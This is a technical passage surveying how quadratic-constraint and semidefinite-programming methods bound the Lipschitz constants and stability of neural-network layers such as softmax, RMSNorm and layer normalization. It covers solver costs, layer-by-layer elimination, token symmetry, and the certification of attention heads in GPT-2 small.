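For RMSNorm, a full-block multiplier can prove the true constant in cases where $\lambda I$ can't. In the earlier two-unit example, the bound with the single weight $\lambda$ was about twice the true constant. The $Q$ chosen by hand above is valid at the true constant because it only requires $\|W_2JW_1\|\le L_{\text{net}}$ for the layer's own Jacobians.

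Validity is hard to check. Rotating the input of RMSNorm rotates its Jacobian, so the smallest convex set containing all the Jacobians is unchanged by rotation. This set has infinitely many extreme points, so any finite list of points whose convex hull contains it must describe a larger set, and a close fit needs many points when $n$ is large. Layer normalization has the same problem on centred inputs when $n\ge3$.

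The Jacobians do have a simple algebraic form. With $c=x/(r\sqrt n)$ and $\eta=\sqrt\varepsilon/r$,

$$J=\frac{\eta}{\sqrt\varepsilon}\,(I-cc^\top),\qquad \|c\|^2+\eta^2=1 .$$

The condition $u^\top F(J)u\ge0$ is therefore a polynomial inequality in $u$, $c$ and $\eta$, with $(c,\eta)$ on a sphere. A computer can try to prove it by writing the polynomial as a sum of squares plus a term that vanishes on the sphere. This search is a semidefinite program.

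### Computed constraints on bounded regions

Two papers from 2026 compute constraints for a given function on a bounded region. Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, look for quadratic inequalities in the input and output of a scalar function. They fit a quadratic that is positive at sampled points on the function's graph and negative at sampled points away from it. The fit guarantees nothing between the samples, so a sum-of-squares program then verifies the inequality on the whole region. They replace non-polynomial functions such as tanh with a polynomial that has a proven error bound, and verify the inequality on the resulting band.

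For tanh on $[-20,20]$ they obtained eight inequalities this way and added the obvious one, that the output lies between $-1$ and $1$. In random networks, the standard tanh constraints gave output intervals 39% to 95% wider than the new constraints did. The new constraints are slower, taking 378 seconds on the largest networks (six layers of 64 units and 40 inputs), compared with 17.6 seconds for the standard ones.

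Junnarkar, Seiler and Arcak (2026), in *Polynomial Constraints for Robustness Analysis of Nonlinear Systems*, allow polynomials of higher degree. They fit a polynomial $p(v,w)$ numerically and then use a root finder to check that $p(v,\varphi(v))$ doesn't change sign on the chosen interval. For a system of three integrators with a tanh-limited input, degree-six constraints certified a region of attraction 3.38 times as large as a sector bound did. (The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system returns to rest.)

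Neither paper applies its method to a layer that mixes coordinates. Khalife and colleagues restrict theirs to scalar relations. The definition by Junnarkar and colleagues allows vectors, but their examples are tanh and the exponential. Finding the roots of a function of one variable doesn't carry over to many variables. Both papers constrain the function's values, which is what reachability and stability proofs need. A Lipschitz proof would need incremental constraints, which involve twice as many variables.

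Ataei comes closest for softmax, with constraints derived by hand. With $t_j=\log p_j$, Ataei represents $p_j\ge e^{t_j}$ exactly and bounds $p_j$ from above by the straight line joining the ends of the exponential's graph on the known interval. On an interval of width $\omega$, this line exceeds the exponential by at most $\omega^2/8$ times the largest possible $p_j$, so the error is very small when the score ranges are narrow. The constraints use an exponential cone, so they need a more general solver than an LMI does.

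RMSNorm looks like the easier layer for computing a quadratic constraint, because its conditions are already polynomial and need no approximation. But sum-of-squares programs grow so quickly with the number of variables that this is realistic only for narrow layers, unless someone finds a way to exploit the rotational symmetry.

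## Counting decision variables and matrix sizes

The multiplier classes differ by a factor of more than 8,000 in the number of solver unknowns, but most have a main LMI of the same dimension. The table gives both counts for one layer of width $n$ that acts on $m$ tokens. For softmax, a token here means one list of $n$ scores. The remaining rows of the LMI belong to $n_0$ other signals, which are the network's inputs in a Lipschitz proof and the loop's states in a stability proof. The numbers are for $n=64$, $m=8$, one time lag ($N=1$) and $n_0=512$ (eight tokens of width 64).

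| Multiplier class | Layers | Use | Variables | Main LMI dimension | Extra LMIs |
|---|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Scalar, one weight per token | all three | incremental | $m$ = 8 | $n_0+mn$ = 1,024 | none |
| Scalar plus sum identity | softmax, layer normalization | incremental | $2m$ = 16 | $n_0+mn$ = 1,024 | none |
| $H\otimes I_n$ across tokens | all three, if the tokens share an equilibrium | fixed point | $m^2$ = 64 | $n_0+mn$ = 1,024 | none |
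| $H\otimes I_n$ with $N$ lags | same | fixed point | $(2N+1)m^2$ = 192 | $n_0+(2N+1)mn$ = 2,048 | none |
| $D$ and $G$ | RMSNorm; layer normalization on centred inputs | fixed point | $mn^2$ = 32,768 | $n_0+mn$ = 1,024 | $m$ = 8 of size 64 |
| Full-block $Q$ with extreme points | softmax | incremental | $mn(2n+1)$ = 66,048 | $n_0+mn$ = 1,024 | $m\bigl(1+\tfrac{n(n-1)}2\bigr)$ = 16,136 of size 64 |
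| Pairwise gains | softmax | incremental | $m\tfrac{n(n-1)}2$ = 16,128 | $n_0+m\tfrac{n(n-1)}2$ = 16,640 | none |

Per token, $D$ and $G$ have 4,096 free entries and $Q$ has 8,256, with 2,017 side conditions. Pairwise gains increase the number of channels in each softmax from 64 to 2,016. $H$ must satisfy 56 sign conditions and 16 conditions on row and column sums, all linear, so they add very little work for the solver. The sum identity can make the problem slightly smaller. If the analyst restricts each token's output change to vectors that sum to zero, the second weight disappears and the LMI loses one row per token, which leaves 8 variables and 1,016 rows.

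In self-attention, the softmax counts grow quickly with the length of the text. A head that attends over 64 tokens contains 64 softmaxes of width 64, so they need eight times as many variables as the table shows.

The variable counts exclude $L_{\text{net}}^2$ and, in stability proofs, the Lyapunov matrix $P$ that defines the stored energy $x^\top Px$. Requiring $P$ to be positive definite adds an LMI with one row per state.

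### What the solver spends its time on

The standard solvers for LMIs are interior-point methods, which improve the unknowns in a series of steps. Let $d$ be the number of unknowns and $R$ the LMI dimension. In each step the solver factors matrices with $R$ rows, which takes time proportional to $R^3$. It also solves $d$ linear equations, which takes time proportional to $d^3$ and memory proportional to $d^2$ if the equations are dense. *Variational approach for the electronic structure calculation* (2010) lists both cubic terms, along with others that depend on the sparsity of the problem's matrices. The number of steps grows only like $\sqrt R$ for a fixed accuracy, according to *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (2023). *RepLAB* (2019) notes that the $d^3$ term dominates when there are far more unknowns than rows, and that otherwise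 the cubic term for the LMI's blocks usually does.

With one weight per token, $d$ is 9 (counting $L_{\text{net}}^2$) and $R$ is 1,024, so $d^3$ is 729 and $R^3$ is about a billion. If separate weights for all 512 coordinates were valid, $d^3$ would still be only 135 million. Scalar multipliers therefore save little computation, because $d^3$ was already small compared with $R^3$ and the solver still has to factor a matrix as large as before.

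Timings by Fazlyab and colleagues show the same thing for elementwise layers. With one hidden layer, the one-weight version of LipSDP has two unknowns at any width. Its running time still grew by a factor of 166, from 2.85 seconds, when they widened the layer from 500 to 3,000 units. Cubic growth would give a factor of 216. At both widths, using a single weight instead of one per neuron cut the running time by less than half.

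For the larger classes, the main computational burden comes from the number of unknowns, $d$. Storing half of the symmetric matrix for the $d$ equations in double precision takes $4d^2$ bytes, or about 4.3 GB for $D$ and $G$ and 17 GB for $Q$, before the solver stores anything else. Faster algorithms help only to a limited extent. The method in *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) still takes time proportional to $dR^2$ per step, which is the time needed to read the problem's data when its matrices are dense.

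Pairwise gains are the only class without lags that enlarges the main LMI. For one hidden layer, a short calculation avoids this. Let the columns of $B$ be the vectors $b_{ij}=e_i-e_j$ for all pairs and all tokens. Then $A=B^\top W_1$ maps an input change to the score differences, and $C=W_2B$ maps the pair responses to the output change. Put the weights $t_{ij}>0$ into a diagonal matrix $T$ and eliminate the pair responses with a Schur complement. Both $T$ and $T^{-1}$ appear in the result, but a second diagonal matrix $S$ with $s_{ij}t_{ij}\ge1$ can replace $T^{-1}$ without loss:

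$$\begin{bmatrix}L_{\text{net}}^2I-\tfrac1{32}A^\top TA & -\tfrac18A^\top C^\top\\ -\tfrac18CA & I-\tfrac12CSC^\top\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

This matrix has one row per network input and one per network output. With 512 of each, its dimension falls from 16,640 to 1,024. However, the number of unknowns doubles, and the solver must handle 16,128 conditions $s_{ij}t_{ij}\ge1$, each of which is a $2\times2$ LMI.

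### Lags and the Lyapunov matrix

In a stability proof, $P$ can have far more unknowns than the multiplier. For a loop with 512 states, $P$ has 131,328 unknowns before the analyst adds any lags, and storing half of the equation matrix takes 69 GB. At that size, using a multiplier with 64 unknowns instead of 8 makes no practical difference.

A filter with one lag stores the previous input and output of every coordinate, which adds $2mn=1{,}024$ states. A Lyapunov matrix for these states alone has 524,800 unknowns. Including the loop's 512 states raises this to 1,180,416 unknowns, and half of the equation matrix would take 5.6 TB. The analyst can halve the number of filter states by comparing outputs only with past inputs, because the filter then stores only the combination $Lv-w$ for each coordinate.

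Lags are practical when there are few channels. Vahedi Noori and colleagues timed a loop with two channels and four states, where each lag adds four filter states. Going from no lags to three raises the number of unknowns in $P$ from 10 to 136. The average time rose from 0.39 to 0.76 seconds with constraints for general slope-restricted functions, and from 0.46 to 1.34 seconds with constraints specific to ReLU.

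They also prove that a longer filter can't worsen the best bound. With the general constraints, adding a first lag lowered the bound on the loop's gain from 14.22 to 1.787, a second lowered it to 1.698, and a third didn't improve it further. An analyst can therefore add lags one at a time and stop when the bound no longer improves.

### Eliminating one layer at a time

A deep network's LMI has a row for every unit in every layer, but most of its entries are zero. Each layer's constraint involves only that layer's output and the previous layer's, so the nonzero blocks lie on the diagonal and next to it. The analyst can eliminate the layers one at a time with Schur complements, without building the whole matrix. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* writes this elimination as a recursion for elementwise layers.

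With one weight per layer, the recursion also works for softmax and the normalizations. If layer $k$ has Lipschitz constant $L_k$, we replace its weight matrix $W_k$ by $\hat W_k=L_kW_k$, which turns its cocoercivity inequality into the version with constant 1. Starting from $M_1=I$, compute

$$M_{k+1}=2\lambda_kI-\lambda_k^2\,\hat W_kM_k^{-1}\hat W_k^\top,\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{c_k}{\|\hat W_kM_k^{-1}\hat W_k^\top\|},\qquad 0<c_k<2 .$$

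Every $M_k$ is then positive definite. If $M$ is the recursion's matrix after the last nonlinear layer and $W_{\text{out}}$ is the output matrix, the square root of $\|W_{\text{out}}M^{-1}W_{\text{out}}^\top\|$ is a valid Lipschitz bound that can be computed without solving a semidefinite program.

Setting $c_k=1$ gives the earlier method ECLipsE-Fast, and leaving $c_k$ free gives ECLipsE-SN. The same paper proposes three other formulas, ECLipsE-GC, ECLipsE-GCS and ECLipsE-Shift. They give each coordinate its own weight, so they aren't valid for the coupled layers.

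For the earlier two-unit ReLU network with $W_1=\mathrm{diag}(2,\tfrac12)$ and $W_2=\mathrm{diag}(\tfrac12,2)$, the recursion gives 2.87 with $c_1=1$ and the one-weight optimum of $\tfrac{17}8$ with $c_1=\tfrac{32}{17}$. The choice $c_1=1$ is worse because it does not depend on $W_2$. Replacing ReLU with RMSNorm multiplies both values by $1/\sqrt\varepsilon$.

Xu and Sivaranjani (2025), in *ECLipsE-Gen-Local*, account for the next matrix by solving a small semidefinite program at each layer. The version of their method with one weight per layer would find $\tfrac{17}8$ in this example. The running time grows linearly with depth, so a user can estimate the total after the first layer. They also narrow each neuron's slope interval on a small input region, which for the coupled layers can only mean lowering $L_k$.

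Splitting a network into completely independent layers removes the benefit of solving a semidefinite program. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) splits LipSDP this way, and the result is exactly the product of the norms of the weight matrices, which can be computed without one.

### Residual connections and feedback loops

Transformer blocks have residual connections, which add a block's input to its output. Juston, Norris and colleagues (2025) show in *L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* that such a connection puts extra entries in the corners of the LMI, linking the block's input to its last layer, so the simple elimination no longer applies. They instead use a sufficient test, which requires each diagonal entry to exceed the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. They found this test so strict that it suppresses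 the nonlinear part and makes the network behave almost like a linear map.

One can also treat the blocks like time steps. Let $\Delta x_k$ be the change in the input of block $k$, and look for positive definite matrices $X_k$ such that $\Delta x_k^\top X_k\Delta x_k$ never increases from one block to the next. Each block then has its own LMI, with rows only for its input and its inner layers. If the $X_k$ are unrestricted, this approach is no more conservative than the joint LMI, but each $X_k$ has 131,328 unknowns when the block's input has 512 entries. If each $X_k$ is a multiple of the identity, it has only one unknown, and the resulting bound is the product of the blocks' Lipschitz bounds.

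In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) apply layer-by-layer elimination to a deep network inside a feedback loop. They tested elementwise networks with 50 units per layer on a laptop with 16 GB of memory. Solving the full LMI worked up to 60 layers, where it has about 3,000 rows, but ran out of memory at 80. Their reduced LMIs keep only the last two layers, so they have about 100 rows at any depth.

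With closed-form weights for the earlier layers, this method handled 5,000 layers, or 250,000 units. Solving a small semidefinite program for each layer instead took more than an hour at that depth. For a loop with one state and 5,000 layers, the best closed-form weights, which differ between coordinates, bounded the gain by 6.92. With one weight per layer, the version that carries over to softmax and the normalizations, the bound was 8.52. Replacing the network by its Lipschitz constant, also computed with one weight per layer, gave a bound of 10.61.

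### Chordal decomposition

Chordal decomposition also uses the pattern of zeros, but the solver can still optimize the weights. The pattern defines a graph with one node per signal and an edge wherever the LMI has a nonzero entry. The graph is chordal if every cycle of four or more nodes has an edge joining two nodes that are not consecutive in the cycle. The matrix is then negative semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of smaller negative semidefinite matrices, each covering one fully connected group of signals. In a chain of layers, each group contains the signals of two neighbouring layers.

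For a network with 12 nonlinear layers of 512 units each and 512 inputs, the joint LMI has 6,656 rows. The chordal decomposition replaces it with 12 LMIs of 1,024 rows each. But neighbouring LMIs share a layer, and the solver must compute how to divide that layer's block between them. This adds 131,328 unknowns for each of the 11 shared layers, or 1.4 million in total, while the multipliers have only 96 weights (one per token in each layer). The solver must also exploit the sparsity of its equations, or it will run out of memory. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, the chordal version gave the same bounds as the full LMI and also failed at 80 layers.

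*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* also exploits the chain structure. Its analysis of a MaxMin network with eight layers of 256 units took 612 seconds on a notebook computer.

### Symmetry between tokens

Neither elimination nor chordal decomposition reduces the size of a single layer, and with many tokens one layer can already be too large. At width 768 and 1,024 tokens, the output of one normalization layer has 786,432 entries, and a dense square matrix with that many rows takes about 5 TB.

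Symmetry can reduce the number of unknowns if the linear part of the problem treats all tokens alike. Permuting the tokens then turns one valid certificate into another. Since LMIs are convex, the average over all permutations is also a valid certificate with the same bound. Restricting the search to certificates that treat all tokens alike therefore doesn't worsen the bound. The matrix $H$ then has one value on the diagonal and one off it, so it has 2 unknowns instead of 64.

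The main LMI also splits into one block for the average over the tokens and a second block, repeated $m-1$ times, for deviations from that average. In the worked case, a matrix with 1,024 rows reduces to two different blocks with 128 rows each, and this block size does not depend on the number of tokens. The Lyapunov matrix for one lag shrinks from 1,180,416 unknowns to 37,056. *RepLAB* computes such block decompositions numerically for symmetry groups in general.

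Real transformers only partly satisfy this condition. Position information added to the network's input cancels in a Lipschitz proof, which uses only differences. A causal mask, which prevents tokens from attending to later ones, breaks the permutation symmetry, as do tokens with different equilibria in a stability proof. If only one token's input may change, the analyst can still use permutations of the others.

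### First-order and low-rank solvers

First-order solvers avoid the $d$ linear equations. Wang and colleagues used one called EP-LipSDP, which rewrites LipSDP as a problem about eigenvalues and has the same optimal bound. It worked at 100 layers, where the full LMI had already failed, but ran out of memory at 5,000. Each step can still be slow, because a full eigenvalue decomposition takes time proportional to the cube of the total number of neurons, according to *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks*.

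With scalar multipliers there are few equations to solve, so avoiding them with a first-order solver saves time only if the solver finds the largest eigenvalue without a full decomposition. Power iteration does this by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix, which takes little computation when the matrix is sparse. A solver that stops early may return weights that slightly violate the LMI. For a chain of layers, the analyst can put these weights into the recursion above, which gives a valid bound if all the matrices $M_k$ are positive definite, though it may not be the best bound.

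The number of unknowns is the main obstacle for $D$, $G$, $Q$ and large Lyapunov matrices, and some interior-point methods are designed for this case. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) solved a problem with 5,024 rows and 631,000 unknowns in about eight hours on a workstation with 16 GB of memory. Storing the usual equation matrix would have taken 1,600 GB. In *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming* (2024), the time per iteration grows with the cube of the number of rows and doesn't depend on the number of unknowns. Both methods rely on the dual problem having a low-rank solution, which isn't guaranteed for these multipliers.

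## Numerical experiments on small networks and on GPT-2

No published experiment seems to use a solver to search for quadratic-constraint multipliers in a network with softmax, layer normalization or RMSNorm. Ataei's overview of attention verifiers lists linear bounds, zonotopes, convex softmax bounds, mixed-integer programs and randomized smoothing, but no method of this kind. The closest multiplier experiments use sorting layers or ReLU, so they are only analogues.

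The largest experiment with softmax itself is Ataei's study of GPT-2 small. It uses a different relaxation, and its main test changes the tokens after layer normalization, so it doesn't test the normalization. Two smaller experiments checked only softmax's Lipschitz constant of $\tfrac12$. Nair measured slopes in trained models, and *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* used an optimizer to search for the steepest point.

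### Sorting networks

*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* tests its constraints on MaxMin networks that recognize handwritten digits with more than 96% accuracy. The table's lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant are the largest slopes found at 200,000 random inputs. The last column gives the time taken to solve the semidefinite program on a laptop.

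| Network | Lower limit | MaxMin constraints | Product of norms | Time (s) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 layers of 16 | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 54 |
| 2 layers of 128 | 55.4 | 70.9 | 80.0 | 182 |
| 5 layers of 64 | 232 | 387 | 521 | 360 |
| 8 layers of 256 | 207 | 642 | 934 | 612 |
| 18 layers of 32 | 267 | 17,432 | 73,405 | 64 |
| 18 layers of 128 | 536 | 24,271 | 74,167 | 300 |

The certified bound's advantage over the product of norms grows with depth, from 4% on the smallest network to a factor of 4.2 on the narrower 18-layer one. But its distance from the lower limit found with random inputs grows faster, from 8% to a factor of 65. Random inputs can easily miss the steepest points of a deep network, so the factor of 65 doesn't show how loose the certified bound is. For the smallest network, checking every possible sorting pattern gives an upper bound of 22.02, so the semidefinite program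 is nearly exact there.

The paper also bounds how much the score for the digit 8 can change when every pixel may change by up to the same amount. For the five-layer network with 32 units per layer, the MaxMin constraints give a bound of 2,970, while multiplying norms gives 522,712. The MaxMin constraints are not always stronger than those obtained by rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs, which gave slightly better bounds on two of the two-layer networks (871 instead of 886, and 1,033 instead of 1,059).

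All these bounds use $S=P=0$, which made no difference in the paper's tests on feedforward networks. This result doesn't justify dropping terms that fix the sign of $\Delta w$ in a transformer block, where the sign matters because of the residual connections. For softmax and the normalizations, cocoercivity already fixes the sign.

The improvement over the product of norms may not carry over in full to normalization layers. The solver chooses a separate $\lambda$ for each of the 64 pairs in a 128-unit MaxMin layer, but a normalization layer of the same width has only one $\lambda$ per token.

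### ReLU without memory

In their 2024 paper, Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the complete class of constraints for ReLU on a feedback loop with four states and four ReLUs. A factor $\alpha$ scales the signal that the ReLUs feed back into the loop. They could prove stability up to $\alpha\approx0.70$ with older ReLU constraints and up to about 1.10 with the complete class. Computing 20 gain bounds took 17.5 seconds with the older constraints and 22.1 seconds with the complete class.

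Part of this improvement may come from how the solver checks copositivity. The test is exact for the four-row matrices in the complete class, but may not be exact for the eight-row matrices in the older one. The complete class also requires $2^n$ such matrices, which is only 16 for this loop but quickly becomes too many as layers widen.

The same paper proves that adding doubly hyperdominant matrices to the older ReLU constraints gains nothing. The older constraints use the facts that $w_i(v_i-w_i)=0$, $w_i\ge 0$ and $w_i\ge v_i$, and any constraint from a doubly hyperdominant matrix is already a combination of them. A general multiplier class can therefore become redundant once other constraints describe a layer well enough. For RMSNorm about the origin, the matrices $D$ and $G$ already give a complete description at a single time. For softmax, the polytope conditions only approximate the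 corresponding complete class of incremental constraints.

Their Lipschitz example is a network with three inputs, two outputs and three ReLUs in two hidden layers. Diagonal multipliers give an upper bound of 1.2528, and the complete class of incremental constraints lowers it to 1.1817. The largest ratio of output distance to input distance among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817, so the second bound is exact to the printed digits. The solver took 3.6 seconds with the complete class and 0.3 seconds with diagonal multipliers.

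They also added the new inequality for pairs of coordinates, $(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2+2\Delta w_i\Delta w_j\ge0$, to the diagonal multipliers, but the bound stayed at 1.2528. This is a little discouraging because the inequality also holds for softmax, although a single network with three ReLUs is weak evidence.

### ReLU with memory

Comparing signals across time had a much larger effect. In March 2026, Vahedi Noori and colleagues used filters with $N$ lags in either direction to bound the gain of the four-state, two-ReLU loop whose solver times appeared earlier. For general slope-restricted functions, these filters are noncausal Zames–Falb multipliers, so the second row of the table shows what these multipliers achieve in a small recurrent network. The rows marked "blocks" use an older method that groups $N+1$ time steps into one large step and applies constant constraints to each group.

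| Constraints | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Slope-restricted, blocks | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |
| Slope-restricted, filters | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| ReLU, blocks | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| ReLU, filters | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |

Adding one lag lowers the general bound by a factor of eight. The resulting bound is tighter than the 4.017 obtained by using all the paper's ReLU constraints at a single time. Filters also make better use of computing time than blocks. The ReLU filter with one lag gave a bound of 1.554 in 0.62 seconds, while blocks of four steps gave 2.357 in 0.79 seconds. Constraints on blocks never compare signals in different blocks.

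These multipliers compare different coordinates as well as different times, and softmax doesn't allow the first kind of comparison. The table doesn't separate the two effects, but the loop is small enough to do so by hand. With $d$ as the outside input and $w_1$ as the output, it reads

$$v=G(z)\,w+d,\qquad G(z)=\begin{bmatrix}\dfrac{-0.13}{z-0.98}&\dfrac{0.21}{z-0.92}\\[2mm]\dfrac{-0.3}{z-0.97}&\dfrac{-0.1}{z-0.91}\end{bmatrix},$$

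where $z$ advances a signal by one time step. A constant multiplier $T$ can prove stability only if the Hermitian part of $T(G-I)$, the average of the matrix and its conjugate transpose, is negative definite at every frequency. Take $T=I$ and a frequency of 0.05 radians per step. The diagonal entries of the Hermitian part are both about $-1.86$, but the off-diagonal entries have magnitude 2.88, so the condition fails.

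Separate weights don't help, because with weights 1 and $r$ the condition at this frequency becomes approximately $27.1r^2-12.7r+5.1<0$, which no real $r$ satisfies. The bound of 14.22 therefore relies on comparing the two coordinates. Such comparisons are not valid for softmax, but they are valid about the origin for RMSNorm scaled to Lipschitz constant 1, because the symmetric part of a doubly hyperdominant matrix is a permitted $D$ and its skew part is a permitted $G$.

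A scalar filter with one lag is valid for every layer that maps zero to zero, has Lipschitz constant 1 and is the gradient of a convex potential. One such layer is twice the deviation of a softmax from its equilibrium. With $m_0=1$ and $m_1=-0.95$, the filter is $1-0.95z^{-1}$ times the identity. The stability condition now holds at every frequency on the grid tested, and the gain bound for all these layers is about 4.3.

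Most of the improvement from memory therefore remains in this loop. The hand-picked scalar filter gives a bound less than a third of 14.22, and a solver could probably find a lower one. But the filter's bound is still above the 1.787 obtained by comparing across both coordinates and time. Like other results that use lags, it doesn't cover incremental gain.

### One attention head in GPT-2

*Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, November 2026) considers one attention head at a time. It lets each token move anywhere in a small ball around its actual value and aims to bound how far the head's output can then move in a chosen direction.

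The scores contain products of two token perturbations, and the output contains products of attention weights and token perturbations. Ataei collects all perturbations and weights in a vector $\xi$ and replaces their products $\xi\xi^\top$ with a new symmetric matrix $Y$. Scores and output are then linear in the unknowns. The solver requires

$$\begin{bmatrix}1&\xi^\top\\ \xi&Y\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

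Every actual input gives a matrix $Y=\xi\xi^\top$ that satisfies this condition, but so do some matrices that no input produces, so the result is an upper bound. This *moment relaxation* is closely related to the methods in the earlier sections because its dual problem puts a nonnegative weight on each quadratic inequality, as the S-procedure does. For softmax, however, Ataei uses the exponential cones and straight-line bounds described earlier, which don't fit into an LMI.

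One of the quadratic inequalities turned out to be crucial. If $a_j$ is an attention weight known to lie between $a_j^{\text{lo}}$ and $a_j^{\text{hi}}$, then

$$(a_j-a_j^{\text{lo}})(a_j^{\text{hi}}-a_j)\ge0 .$$

On small artificial heads, the error of the bound grew in proportion to the square of the perturbation radius. When Ataei used the weaker inequality $a_j^2\le a_j$ instead, the error grew almost linearly with the radius, with exponents between 1.10 and 1.35 rather than about 2.

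The output changes in proportion to the radius, so an error that shrinks with the square of the radius becomes negligible for small perturbations. But if a global Lipschitz constant is twice the slope at the actual input, its bound is about twice the actual change in the output, however small the perturbation is. A certificate that uses one weight per layer, with constants that cover all inputs, has the same weakness.

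The GPT-2 test covered all 144 heads on five short texts of 19 to 22 tokens. Each token's ball had a radius proportional to the token's length, and the chosen direction was that of the head's unperturbed output. Ataei measures the error as a share of the output's total range of movement. At a radius of 0.1% of token length, with five tokens in view, the median error was 0.93%. It rose to 1.9% at a radius of 0.2% and to 9.8% at 1%. When all tokens could move, the median exponent for small radii was 2.04, close to the predicted value of 2.

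The bounds are accurate only for very small perturbations. Once the logarithm of an attention weight can vary by more than about 1, several tokens can compete for attention, and every method tested on the artificial heads gives loose bounds. GPT-2 small reaches this threshold at a radius of only about 0.4%. Splitting the range of a score in half and certifying each half separately tightens the bounds. On one text, 24 semidefinite programs per head reduced the median gap between the certified bound and the largest output found from 8.7% to 2.0% at a radius of 1%.

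Softmax has the smaller Lipschitz constant $L=0.18$ when one token's attention weight provably stays above 0.9 throughout the allowed region. For GPT-2 small, this improvement would rarely be available at these radii. Ataei could certify in only two of the 6,480 cases that the same token had the highest score throughout the region, and even then its attention weight need not exceed 0.9.

The method is slow even for short texts. An exact reduction removes the directions that don't affect a head's output, which leaves 192 of the 768 dimensions per token. With five tokens, the moment matrix has 966 rows and the program takes a median of 22 seconds. With nine tokens the program takes 115 seconds, and with thirteen the matrix has 2,510 rows and the program takes 382 seconds. Ataei also describes a version whose size grows only linearly with the number of tokens and that has the same theoretical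 error bound, but doesn't measure its accuracy.

Solver errors can make a valid relaxation return an invalid bound. In 230 of 60,154 semidefinite programs from a preliminary run on artificial heads, the solver's value was below an output that some input reached, by at most 0.00066. Ataei therefore takes the dual weights from the solver, adjusts them to satisfy their sign conditions and recomputes the bound with an allowance for rounding. An analyst who uses quadratic constraints needs a similar check.

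### Why the query causes the difficulty

Ataei's proofs show why the product of query and key, and not softmax, makes certification hard. The query comes from the reading token, and each key comes from a token it reads. Let token $j$ have score $s_j$ and value $h_j$ in the chosen direction. The output is a weighted average of the values, and it exceeds a number $\beta$ exactly when

$$\sum_j e^{s_j}(h_j-\beta)>0 .$$

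If the query is fixed, each term depends on only one token, so one can maximize the terms separately and search for the $\beta$ at which the total is zero. This gives the exact worst case with softmax included, in a median of 0.13 seconds per GPT-2 head.

If the query also moves, all the terms depend on it and the separation fails. Ataei proves that the problem can then be hard even with two tokens. Let the entries of the query $u$ and the key $u'$ range between $-1$ and $1$, and let their score be $u^\top Qu'$. For a suitable matrix $Q$ built from a graph, the largest score is four times the graph's maximum cut, which is the largest number of edges that can run between the two groups when its nodes are split in two. The head's output increases with the score, so an efficient exact certificate would also give an efficient way to find the maximum cut, a well-known hard problem.

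Approximate answers can also be hard to compute. Unless P equals NP, no efficient method can always come within $\tfrac1{200}$ of the output's range when the score can vary over an interval of length between 1.12 and 2. This result is for tokens in boxes, and the corresponding question is open for more than two tokens in balls.

The measurements agree with the theory. At a radius of 1%, the median error was 2.2% with a fixed query and 9.8% when the query could move. Part of the increase arises because the attention weights vary more when the query moves, by a factor of about 2.4 on a logarithmic scale.

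An analyst who wants to certify a whole attention head with quadratic constraints therefore also needs constraints for the product of query and key.

### Linear bounds and other softmax relaxations

The main alternatives to semidefinite methods replace each nonlinear operation with simpler bounds and pass these through the network. CROWN bounds each operation above and below with linear functions. A variant, α-CROWN, also optimizes the slopes of these functions. In the versions that Ataei tested, both treat softmax as a single operation and use convex bounds that Wei and colleagues published in 2023.

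The table compares median errors on GPT-2 small with five tokens in view, again as a share of the output's range of movement. The last column is the median ratio of the CROWN error to the conic error for the same head, text and radius.

| Query | Radius | CROWN | α-CROWN | Conic | Ratio |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| fixed | 0.2% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 0.39% | 4.4 |
| fixed | 1% | 11.3% | 9.0% | 2.2% | 4.5 |
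| fixed | 2% | 25.5% | 19.9% | 4.8% | 4.7 |
| moving | 0.1% | 8.3% | 7.2% | 0.93% | 7.8 |
| moving | 0.2% | 18.6% | 15.9% | 1.9% | 8.6 |
| moving | 1% | 217% | 172% | 9.8% | 22.2 |

The conic bound was tighter in all 5,760 comparisons, typically by a factor of four to twenty. But CROWN needed only 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per case, and α-CROWN less than a second. For small perturbations and a fixed query, CROWN may be accurate enough. An even simpler method, which tracks only an interval for each quantity, was useless here because its errors were 5.7 to 19 times the output's entire range.

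More optimization doesn't close the gap. On one text, Ataei ran α-CROWN for up to 500 iterations, and the median ratio changed by less than 0.1%. A theorem in the same paper offers an explanation. If $K$ is positive semidefinite and the perturbation $\delta$ has length at most $\rho$, the largest value of the quadratic function $\tfrac12\delta^\top K\delta$ is $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the largest eigenvalue of $K$. A method that bounds the squared terms one by one gives a bound of at least $\tfrac12\rho^2$ times the sum of all the eigenvalues.

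In an extreme example, bounding the squared coordinates separately overestimates the largest change in layer normalization's variance by a factor of 767 at width 768. A semidefinite program that treats the variance as a single quadratic form gives the exact value. This supports using quadratic constraints on layers that mix coordinates, but only the variance is a quadratic form, so the square root and division that follow still need separate constraints.

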